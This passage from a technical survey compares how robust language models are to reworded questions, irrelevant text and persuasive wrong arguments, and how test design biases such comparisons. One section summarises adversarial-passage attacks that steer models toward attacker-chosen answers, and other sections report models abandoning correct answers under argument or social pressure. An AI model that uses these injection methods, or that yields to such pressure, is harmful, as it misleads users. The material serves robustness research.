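3. They removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until there were few easy questions left to remove.

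Each of the 18 models was used in turn as the adversary to filter the MNLI questions, and all 18 were tested on each resulting set. Scores were averaged over several training and filtering runs. Stronger adversaries left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest adversary, where guessing would give about 33%.

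The ranking of the models changed depending on which adversary was used to filter the questions. Some of this was chance, since most scores on the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets were between 35% and 45%, and a few questions could move a model several places. But when a model had helped filter the questions, it usually fell several places from its rank on the full set, and it never rose. Chance doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up.

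Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and they agreed less on the questions that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong therefore also selects questions with doubtful answer keys, as happens in searches for misleading wordings. Phang and colleagues filtered existing questions rather than rewording them, but the bias should carry over to a search, because both methods keep whatever the source model gets wrong. They advise testing many models and not judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model that helped to build it.

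A model that helps write a test may gain an advantage on it. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the items for *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), and the study flags that model's results because they may reflect familiarity with its own way of writing. Using a writer outside the comparison is safer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 at finding errors in logged reasoning, and used a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write the paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* went further and ignored the tested models' answers when deciding which paraphrases to keep.

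### Every model as source and target

A fixed list of neutral rewordings avoids the bias but gives little information about the worst case. To compare models using a search for adversarial wordings, the tester should search against each model and then try every resulting set of wordings on every model. Suppose an attacker starts from the same 200 questions for each of three models, X, Y and Z. It gets 20 attempts per question against each model and submits its best wording for every question, including those where it never succeeded. All three models then answer all the wordings again. The table gives invented error rates.

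| Wordings found against | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 14% | 22% |
| Y | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| Z | 10% | 12% | 34% |
| No model (original questions) | 4% | 5% | 7% |

A tester who had searched only against X would have ranked it last, with 30% errors compared with 14% for Y and 22% for Z. The full table allows two fairer comparisons. The first uses the diagonal, which gives each model's error rate when the search targets that model: 30% for X, 26% for Y and 34% for Z. Y does best here. The second compares each pair of models on the wordings found against the third. On the wordings found against Z, X makes 10% errors and Y 12%. On those found against Y, X makes 12% and Z 20%. X may therefore be the best choice against wordings found by searching other models, though the gap between X and Y is only 4 questions out of 200 and could easily be chance.

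Averaging each column without its diagonal entry would be less fair, because X would be tested on the wordings found against Y and Z, while Y would be tested on those found against X and Z. If the wordings found against one model are unusually strong, they worsen the average of every model except that one.

The budgets have to match too. Equal numbers of attempts are best for comparing robustness, while equal spending is better for estimating what an attack would cost, since some models cost far more per answer. The full design is expensive because seven models need 7 searches and 49 rounds of answers, plus repeats.

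### Models that set questions for one another

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, used a similar design with new questions instead of rewordings. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played 50 rounds of a game. In each round, every model tried to write a short program and a multiple-choice question about what it would print, with nine wrong options. Software ran the program to find the right answer, so no model had to act as judge. All six models then answered every question, including their own. Under the instructions, a model earned rewards for writing valid questions and for answering correctly.

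The researchers took two precautions that would help any wording test. They rejected any question too similar to one the same model had already posed, which stopped models from repeating a trick. They also asked each question many times, with the options in different orders, until the standard error of a model's score was below 5 percentage points.

The models were ranked with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both after every result. Two models drew if their scores on a question differed by less than 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked well above the others. In another run, questions written by four weaker models were enough to distinguish Claude Sonnet 3.5 from Claude Sonnet 4, and the ranking changed little when those two also wrote questions.

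Gould and colleagues report that models can write questions that favour themselves. Four of the six models outscored every rival on the questions they wrote, but the comparison included only questions that the model that wrote them (the setter) answered correctly more than 55% of the time. This filter removes questions the setter tends to get wrong but keeps those its rivals get wrong, so it inevitably gives the setter some advantage. This is the reverse of the bias against the source model. The models also produced different numbers of valid questions, so those that produced more had more influence on the ranking. Weighting each setter equally would correct this.

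If the game were adapted to test rewording, each model would rewrite the same starting questions for the others to answer. Someone would then have to check that the answers marked as right were still right. The original game didn't need this check because it established the right answers by running a program.

### What Brittlebench measured

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues (most of them at Meta), uses 15 fixed kinds of change instead of a search. They ran it on six multiple-choice benchmarks with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the worst change in each group, with 95% intervals from resampling the benchmarks.

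| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Typos, missing common words, merged or split words, two kinds of extra spaces | 6.49 (4.22 to 10.12) | 9.32 (4.08 to 17.22) |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.87 (0.15 to 4.77) | 0.77 (0.00 to 10.91) |
| Additions | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 (0.32 to 4.50) | 4.75 (0.58 to 11.56) |
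| Paraphrases | New words, new structure or free rewriting | 0.38 (0.00 to 1.49) | 5.66 (0.69 to 12.35) |
| Average of the four | | 2.58 | 5.13 |

Some of the changes were severe. The typo program had a 50% chance of altering each word, so it produced far more typos than most customers would make. Pairs of changes lowered accuracy even more, by up to about 45% for Qwen3-8B on MMLU.

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance as follows:

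Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

Here D stands for the question and P for the wording. The first term measures how much the share of right answers differs between questions. The second measures how much answers to the same question vary between wordings. Suppose a model answers four questions, getting two right in every wording, one right in half the wordings and one wrong in every wording. The total variance is 0.234, of which 0.172 comes from the questions and 0.063 from the wording. The wording's share of the total, which the researchers call brittleness, is 27%.

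Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for over half of the variance across models. Each condition ran only once, so these shares also include ordinary random variation. The researchers therefore describe them as upper limits on the effect of wording.

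The brittleness share is a poor way to rank models, because it depends on how many questions a model always gets wrong. A model that is right in every wording on 99 of 100 questions, and in half the wordings on the last, has a brittleness share of 50%. A second model that is always right on 60 questions, always wrong on 30 and right half the time on 10 has a share of 11%, although its answers depend on the wording for ten times as many questions. The wording part of the variance, before division by the total, puts the models in a sensible order, with 0.0025 for the first and 0.025 for the second.

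The finding that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases covers only the six open models, so it does not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would change places. It also counts any change in the order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the order changed. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation between the original and changed rankings was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for line breaks at the ends. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving one model by three places gives 0.66. Line breaks therefore changed the ranking substantially, while spaces around punctuation typically did little more than swap two neighbours.

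### Did GPT-5 really lose more than Claude?

On the table's average, GPT-5 lost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.5, but the gap is smaller on some other measures. For the worst word-level change, the error ratio was 1.30 for Claude and 1.36 for GPT-5. Claude also lost more than GPT-5 from padding, so the overall result depends on weighting the four groups equally. A company whose users often paste text with stray quotation marks might weight the groups differently.

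The intervals overlap in every group. In a paired comparison, overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but an estimate of the difference would be imprecise with only six benchmarks to resample.

Taking the worst change in each group inflates both models' losses, since the worst of several results tends to include some bad luck. This inflation doesn't explain the gap between the models. Averaging the changes within each group, and then across the four groups, gives a loss of 1.0 points for Claude and 3.7 for GPT-5, which is about the same gap as before.

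Reasoning effort is a more serious problem. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original questions, while the open model Qwen3-32B scored 81.5%. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude reason step by step in a separate test, its average loss fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. More reasoning might therefore close only a little of the gap, but GPT-5 could respond differently from Claude.

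GPT-5's results are also strangely uniform. Apart from padding, ten of the twelve changes lowered its accuracy by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, even though they ranged from merged words to free paraphrases. Spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Possibly the score from the single run on the original questions was too high, or something other than the wording differed between the runs. If about 3.5 points of every loss came from such a fault, GPT-5 would have lost 5.8 points to typos, much closer to Claude's 4.3. This is only a suspicion, but repeating the run on the original questions would have tested it.

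Claude's accuracy on the original questions is 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, which excludes replies from which the program could not extract an answer. With typos, missing common words and extra spaces, its accuracy falls by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 in the reasoning analysis. The reasoning analysis also gives more weight to large benchmarks, which may account for some of the difference. The rest would come from the excluded replies, some of which may have contained the right answer.

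The results favour Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, most clearly on paraphrases, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The results do not show which model is more robust at its best settings.

### Arguments for a wrong option

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found much larger differences with a harsher test. They asked seven models 2,052 MMLU questions, with the temperature set to 0 and reasoning switched off. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. This test goes beyond rewording, because the argument is new evidence of a sort and comes after the model has already answered.

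Each model first wrote arguments of 1, 3, 5 and 10 sentences for the wrong options, in a separate session. It then read its own arguments without being told who had written them. In further tests, each model read ten-sentence arguments by the other six models and finally, for each question, the argument that had made the most models switch answers. The table shows how often the models gave up a right answer.

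| Model | Questions eligible | Own arguments, all lengths | Own, ten sentences | Other models', ten sentences | Strongest argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 75.8% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78% | 64.3% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
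| Gemma 4 26B | 87% | 23.0% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 13.6% | 28.1% |

The differences between the most and least stable models are far too large to be chance, but the order of the top three is less certain. GPT-5.1 was the least stable of the three against its own ten-sentence arguments but the most stable against the strongest arguments. It wrote 24.4% of the strongest arguments, more than any other model, so testing each model on its own arguments meant that GPT-5.1 faced especially persuasive ones.

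Differences between the challenged models explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments explained 12.0%. Authorship still mattered, since arguments by Llama 3.1 8B flipped other models 24% of the time on average, while arguments by each of the three steadiest models flipped them at least 57% of the time.

Part of that contrast comes from the design. Each model's average excludes its effect on itself, so Llama 3.1 8B's average leaves out the easiest target, Llama itself, while GPT-5.1's leaves out a harder one. The figures in the table imply that even if all the arguments had been equally persuasive, Llama's average would have been about 40% and GPT-5.1's about 54%.

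Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The argument's content was the same, so this increase measures deference to a claim about authorship. Even without that claim, the prompt included the statement that the reasoning "supports another choice as correct", which may have led some models to switch. A control with the same statement but no argument would show how many.

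The models are hard to rank mainly because each one faced a different set of questions. A question counted only if the model first answered it correctly and had agreed to write at least one argument for a wrong option, which left 59% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 89% for GPT-5.1. Nikeghbal and colleagues argue that this makes Llama's 97.3% a conservative figure, since it covers only questions the model could answer. That is plausible, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

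The mix of subjects also affects the comparison. Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. A model that misses many mathematics questions is therefore scored on a larger share of questions from subjects where flips are common. Comparing the models only on questions for which all seven are eligible would remove this problem. It would hardly change Llama's position, but it could reorder GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 26B, which are only 0.4 points apart.

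Figures from different studies are even harder to compare. Zhao and Yang, for example, define the flip rate differently, dividing by all questions. Even tests with the same name may use different edits. Tran points out that researchers tend to write their own programs to produce typos or paraphrases for each study, and that small differences between these programs make the results incomparable. A shared library of edits helps only if testers also use the same questions and measure.

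### Settings to keep equal

Once the questions and the measure are fixed, five settings can still favour one model.

Reasoning effort is the most important setting, and GPT-5's results illustrate why. Because effort levels are not equivalent across models, a tester should record how many tokens each model used and what its answers cost. It is best to test each model at several levels and treat each level as a separate entry. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, with one entry for no reasoning and another for high effort.

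Every model should get the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. If only one model is told to ignore irrelevant details, that instruction could make it look more robust than the others. Consumer apps add their own hidden instructions, so testing one model through an app and another through a developer interface is unfair.

Tools can change the task completely. Gould and colleagues note that their questions would be trivial for a model that could run code. On arithmetic problems, a calculator prevents calculation errors but not misreadings of the question, so a model with a calculator may seem less sensitive to wording than it is.

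Testers should report the exact model version, because a name like "GPT-5" can cover several releases. Romanou and colleagues, for example, name the dated release they tested, gpt-5-2025-08-07. If a tester runs the original questions in March and the reworded ones in June, the effect of a model update in between could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Running both sets of questions in random order during the same few days avoids this problem.

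Testers should take as much care with the answer format as with the question. When Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks around prompts that included worked examples, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33% to 11%, far below what guessing would achieve, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. The models had copied the prompt's broken spacing into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was sound. Testers should count unreadable replies separately for each model and report the results with and without them.

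A company comparing two products that it will use unmodified should test each with its default settings and included tools, even if these differ. It can then tell which product handles its customers' wording better, but not whether the underlying model or the settings made the difference.

### Which models the evidence covers

No study published as of early December 2026 appears to compare GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on reworded questions with known answers. The evidence on wrong answers comes mainly from models at least one generation older. The table lists some of the most recent tests.

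| Test | Newest models included | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy on changed questions |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B | Right answers abandoned after an argument |
| *Auditing Failure Attribution* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Accuracy at finding errors in paraphrased reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Accuracy after irrelevant text |
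| Parikh | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Agreement on matters with no right answer |

The test with Claude Sonnet 5 detected no effect from replacing the faulty step in the reasoning with a paraphrase. Across 285 records, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +3.5. The test reworded the material under review, not the question, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles differently phrased questions.

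*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) is the closest test of the newest generation. It covers six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the gap in ten sentences, such as one about a soup that was surprisingly ____, answering each 100 times in its own words. It then chose between options, with and without a note that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

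Ten invented participants raised the rival word's share by an average of 49 points when the model itself often used that word. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was close to zero when the rival word had a very different meaning. Several words can fit each gap, so these shifts aren't flips, and they don't show that the models would abandon a correct answer.

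The comparison between models has some common problems. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou built the options from each model's own vocabulary, so Gemini 4 Argon had only 2 questions of the first kind, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had 8. A model that already chose the rival word 40% of the time could shift by at most 60 percentage points, while one that never chose it could shift by 100. They also left every setting except temperature at its default, so reasoning effort may have differed between models.

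Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time when the wording stays the same. The top score is 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The exam doesn't involve rewording, but its results suggest that even leading models' answers to easy questions vary when the wording doesn't, so a wording test of the newest models would still need repeated runs.

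Results for older models are a poor guide to how their successors will perform, even within one company. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's largest loss on its worst-affected questions was less than half of GPT-5.4's. Anyone choosing among the newest models for robustness therefore has to test them directly.

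## Why some models resist better than others

When Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 got almost the same share of MMLU-Pro questions right. But on the tenth of the questions where each model was worst affected, pseudo-words lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.2 points and GPT-5.5's by only 10.0. Researchers have proposed that such differences come from how much a model reasons, how its developer trained it, how large it is, or how it processes text internally. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary one of these factors within a single model or family, so it is harder to apply to a gap between two products. Reasoning can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because neither model used any.

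### Reasoning before the answer

A model that works through a problem may notice that a detail is irrelevant or that a step went wrong. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning protects a model against misleading text. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini addition, multiplication and competition mathematics problems, each with a passage they told the model to ignore. An attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. For the problem about Mira's rolls, where the right answer is 19, these targets would be 42, 20 and 133.

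In one attack, the passage contained many solved problems whose answers were all wrong in the way the attacker wanted. For any length of passage, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, although neither model had special training against it. But with the "times 7" target, success first rose with reasoning, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't work out the product the attacker wanted. An attack that used optimised vectors instead of real words also stayed quite effective at every level of reasoning tested, provided the attacker used enough vectors. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's target was easy to produce.

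The researchers varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, which makes this better evidence of cause than a comparison between models. But they counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer, not how often it was wrong, so a model that gave a different wrong answer, such as 17 to Mira's problem, would count as resisting the attack. In another attack, a language model revised the passage after each failure, up to 25 times. The graphs for this attack plot success against the reasoning used over the whole series of attempts. The series stops at the first success, so failed attacks last longer and use more reasoning. If the graphs show totals, some of the apparent protection would appear even if reasoning had no effect.

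Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning with their pseudo-words. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so they prompted it to work step by step. On MMLU-Pro, its loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points, and its instability from 4.3 to 1.3. For GPT-5.4, moving from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. But moving from medium to high effort did not reduce either model's loss on the worst-affected tenth.

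The kinds of error help explain this pattern. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the errors GPT-5.4 made when it received irrelevant text and didn't use reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, 62% were calculation errors, which a model can often avoid by writing out its steps. On SimpleQA, 96% were false facts, and a model can't work out a forgotten date by reasoning longer. Consistent with this, step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4.1 less on SimpleQA, where it reduced the worst-tail loss only from 11.8 to 7.6 points. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors under irrelevant text, but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

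### When longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning worsens performance. One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, and the answer is always 2. One to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, separate the opening statement from the question.

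Two experiments varied the length of reasoning. The first used phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget to request more or less reasoning. The second left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The table shows how accuracy on questions with numerical distractors changed as reasoning grew longer.

| Model | Testers asked for more reasoning | Model chose the length itself |
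|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | No clear change | Slight fall |

The right-hand column shows only a correlation. A confused model may write more, so the long answers could be wrong even if length does no harm. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not fall when the testers asked for more reasoning, so confusion, rather than length, is the likely explanation for its large drop. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) has the same weakness. It also sorted five answers to each question by length, and found that with distractors present, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model it tested.

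The result for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that reasoning can do harm. In its written reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues observed that models tried to use all the information in the prompt. That is often sensible, because the details people give usually matter, but it fails when the details are there only to mislead.

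When the distractor was code, o3 became more accurate as it reasoned longer, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. So the effect of reasoning depends on the model, the distractor and the difficulty of the question. A model that can count two fruits without reasoning has almost nothing to gain from it, so any change in accuracy will be a loss. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the school arithmetic problems to which Shi and colleagues had added irrelevant sentences. The counting task shows that reasoning can create errors, but it doesn't show that this is likely on ordinary problems.

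### When irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Adding text to a question can change how much a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. They also asked science questions from GPQA Diamond, either alone or after the model had answered an unrelated question. The table shows how much shorter each model's reasoning became and how many points of accuracy it lost.

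| Model | Olympiad, after Shakespeare: shorter by | Accuracy lost | GPQA, after another question: shorter by | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 9.8 | 58% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43% | 6.7 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 5.7 | 63% | 5.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 21% | 4.0 | 58% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 14% | 2.5 | 74% | 0.9 |

On the olympiad problems, the models that cut their reasoning most lost the most accuracy, in the same order. The GPQA results don't support this as an explanation of why some models resist better. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cut its reasoning there by 74%, more than any other model, and lost almost no accuracy, so much of its usual reasoning on the GPQA questions was evidently unnecessary. In a separate test of two models on 30 olympiad problems, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones.

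The models mostly dropped the checking that follows a first answer. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 46% of the time with a long irrelevant text in the prompt, and 21% of the time without it. It also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often with the text present. The reasoning up to that point was identical in both cases, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

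Expressing doubt seems to help models recover from mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of several open models partway through. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably. But when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning so far, the models expressed less doubt and became less accurate.

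If the missing checks cause the errors, restoring them should improve accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning. Of the 5.7 points Gemma 4 31B had lost to the Shakespeare text, the extra check recovered 1.3 with the text still in the prompt and 4.8 after they removed it. Qwen3.5-27B had lost 6.7 points and recovered only 0.7 and 1.5. The check works less well when the irrelevant text is still there, and most of Qwen's lost accuracy came from earlier in its reasoning.

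A 7-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo 3 family was also trained on examples that contained irrelevant text. Before this training, adding a long extract from Shakespeare to competition problems shortened the model's reasoning by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. After training, the extract shortened the reasoning by only 2% but still lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. When the problems followed a long unrelated conversation, the accuracy loss rose slightly after training, from 5.4 to 6.3 points. Shorter reasoning therefore explains at most part of the loss in accuracy.

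Added text does not shorten every model's reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues put pseudo-words before MMLU-Pro questions, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b at high effort became 20% shorter, while GPT-5.5's stayed about the same length and GPT-5.4's grew by 10%. To find out whether the amount of reasoning explains why one model resists better than another, a tester should run both at several effort levels, on questions of varied difficulty, with and without the added text, and record how many tokens each uses. If the gap in resistance disappears when the two models reason for equally long, the amount of reasoning is a likely cause; otherwise, the tester has to look for another cause.

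### Training stages

Training is hard to study in commercial models because their developers release only the finished product. The developers of the OLMo 3 family, however, also publish intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 500 MMLU questions, each preceded by 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

As the model first learned to predict ordinary text, its instability grew gradually along with its knowledge. In the next stage, midtraining, the developers used more carefully selected material. Instability jumped at the start, then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept rising. Later, training the model to imitate example answers barely changed its accuracy but made it much less stable. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then raised both accuracy and instability.

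Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also gone through later training, known as post-training. They found the same direction of change in two other model families. They measured the probability that each model gave to the right option, so the first column of figures shows an average probability rather than a share of right answers. All figures are in percentage points, and none is corrected for noise.

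| Model | Average without irrelevant text | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, post-trained | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Post-training made Gemma much better at the test, but its loss on the worst-affected questions rose by two-thirds. Higher scores don't guarantee stability, because a benchmark score doesn't depend on whether a model gets the same questions right each time. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other 40. After more training, it still gets the 60 right, but also gets each of the other 40 right in about half of all wordings. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but a rewording now flips about 20 answers where none flipped before.

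Part of the measured rise may come from post-training making the model more confident. Suppose a base model chooses between two options, and its score for the right one is higher by 1, which gives that option a probability of 73%. If irrelevant text lowers this difference by 2, the probability drops to 27%. Now suppose post-training triples all the scores without changing their order. The same text then lowers the probability from 95% to 5%. The preferred answer changes in both cases, but the probability falls by 90 points instead of 46. Comparing how often the preferred answer changes before and after post-training would show how much of the rise comes from confidence.

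### Training data

The content of the training data may matter as well as the training stage. Zhang and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 checkpoints made by midtraining the same model on different data mixtures.

| Midtraining data | Average without irrelevant text | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the shared starting point) | 25.4 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| Mainly general text and question answering | 44.9 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
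| Mainly mathematics, code and reasoning | 43.1 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| The developers' final mixture | 47.4 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

The starting model does no better than guessing among four options, so its score has less room to fall than the others. But this can't explain why the mixture of mathematics, code and reasoning left the model more stable than the other specialised mixture did, since both raised the average by similar amounts. One training run for each mixture can't show how much of this difference would recur in a second run.

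The GSM-DC experiments give stronger evidence that training data can make a model more robust. Training a small model on problems with many distractors more than doubled its accuracy on similar problems. This is one way to produce a more robust model, but a commercial model may have become more robust in another way.

To test this cause well, researchers would train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint on equal amounts of data, including irrelevant text for only some of the copies. They would repeat each version with several random seeds to measure how much models vary even when the data is identical. They should then test the models on unfamiliar kinds of wording change, since a model that learns to ignore inserted Shakespeare may still be misled by an irrelevant detail such as a bakery's age.

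### Size

Larger models often resist better than smaller ones from the same family. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models school arithmetic problems with partial solutions to finish. Some solutions contained an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and others switched to an unexpected unit, such as seconds in a problem about hours. Because the changes are in the solution and not the question, they test whether a model notices a problem in the text it has to build on. The table shows how many points each of three Mistral models lost.

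| Model | Arithmetic error | Switched unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 |
| Ministral 8B | 29 | 6 |
| Mistral Large (675B) | 8 | 1 |

A larger model doesn't always resist better than a smaller one from another family. In another version, the solution included a false equation attributed to the problem's author. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points, while the smaller Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B lost 7 each. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.) Likewise, when Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models arguments for wrong answers, size helped within the Llama and Qwen families, but Qwen3.5-4B resisted them more often than Llama 3.3 70B.

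Models in one family often share much of their training data, their tokenizer and their training methods, so size is one of the main differences between them. Models from different families differ in all these ways, so a better training method can outweigh a large difference in size. Even within a family, a larger model may come from a later release or have had more training.

Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted lines relating size to robustness across all 13 models. They measured robustness as accuracy with the changed solution divided by accuracy with the correct one. For arithmetic errors, a model ten times as large scored about 0.19 higher, but for redundant steps the difference was only 0.006. Redundant steps were an easy test, though, since the padded solution in a printed example still contains the final answer.

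The fitted lines are also uncertain because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of their commercial models. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters for most of them. They argue that errors in these guesses matter little on a logarithmic scale, but a tenfold error would move a model across more than a third of their scale, which runs from 3 billion to 2 trillion parameters. It is also unclear which size to use for a model like Mistral Large, which has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them at a time.

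To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same method, then repeat this with a different data set. Researchers have built such families of models, but only with fairly small models. Comparing commercial models by names such as "mini" and "large" is no substitute for this experiment.

### How typos break up words

Typos can split a word into fragments (tokens) that the model has rarely seen together. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested whether these fragments explain the harm that typos do. It damaged 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. It also tried adding fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without damaging any words.

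On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B scored 89% on the original questions, 73% with neighbouring-key typos and 88% with fillers. The other three small open models in the main tests also lost far more from typos than from fillers, so extra length alone is unlikely to explain the losses from typos.

The study links the harm to attention, the process by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token as it reads and writes. Damaged tokens drew a disproportionate share of attention, leaving less for the rest of the question. To test whether this matters, the study recorded the model's internal state on the clean question, then restored parts of that state while the model read the damaged version. With Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic, typos had lowered the score by 34 points. Restoring only the clean pattern of attention increased this loss by 41%. Restoring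 the clean tokens recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. Evidently, directing attention to the right places doesn't help if the words there are still damaged. These figures come from 100 questions and have wide margins of error.

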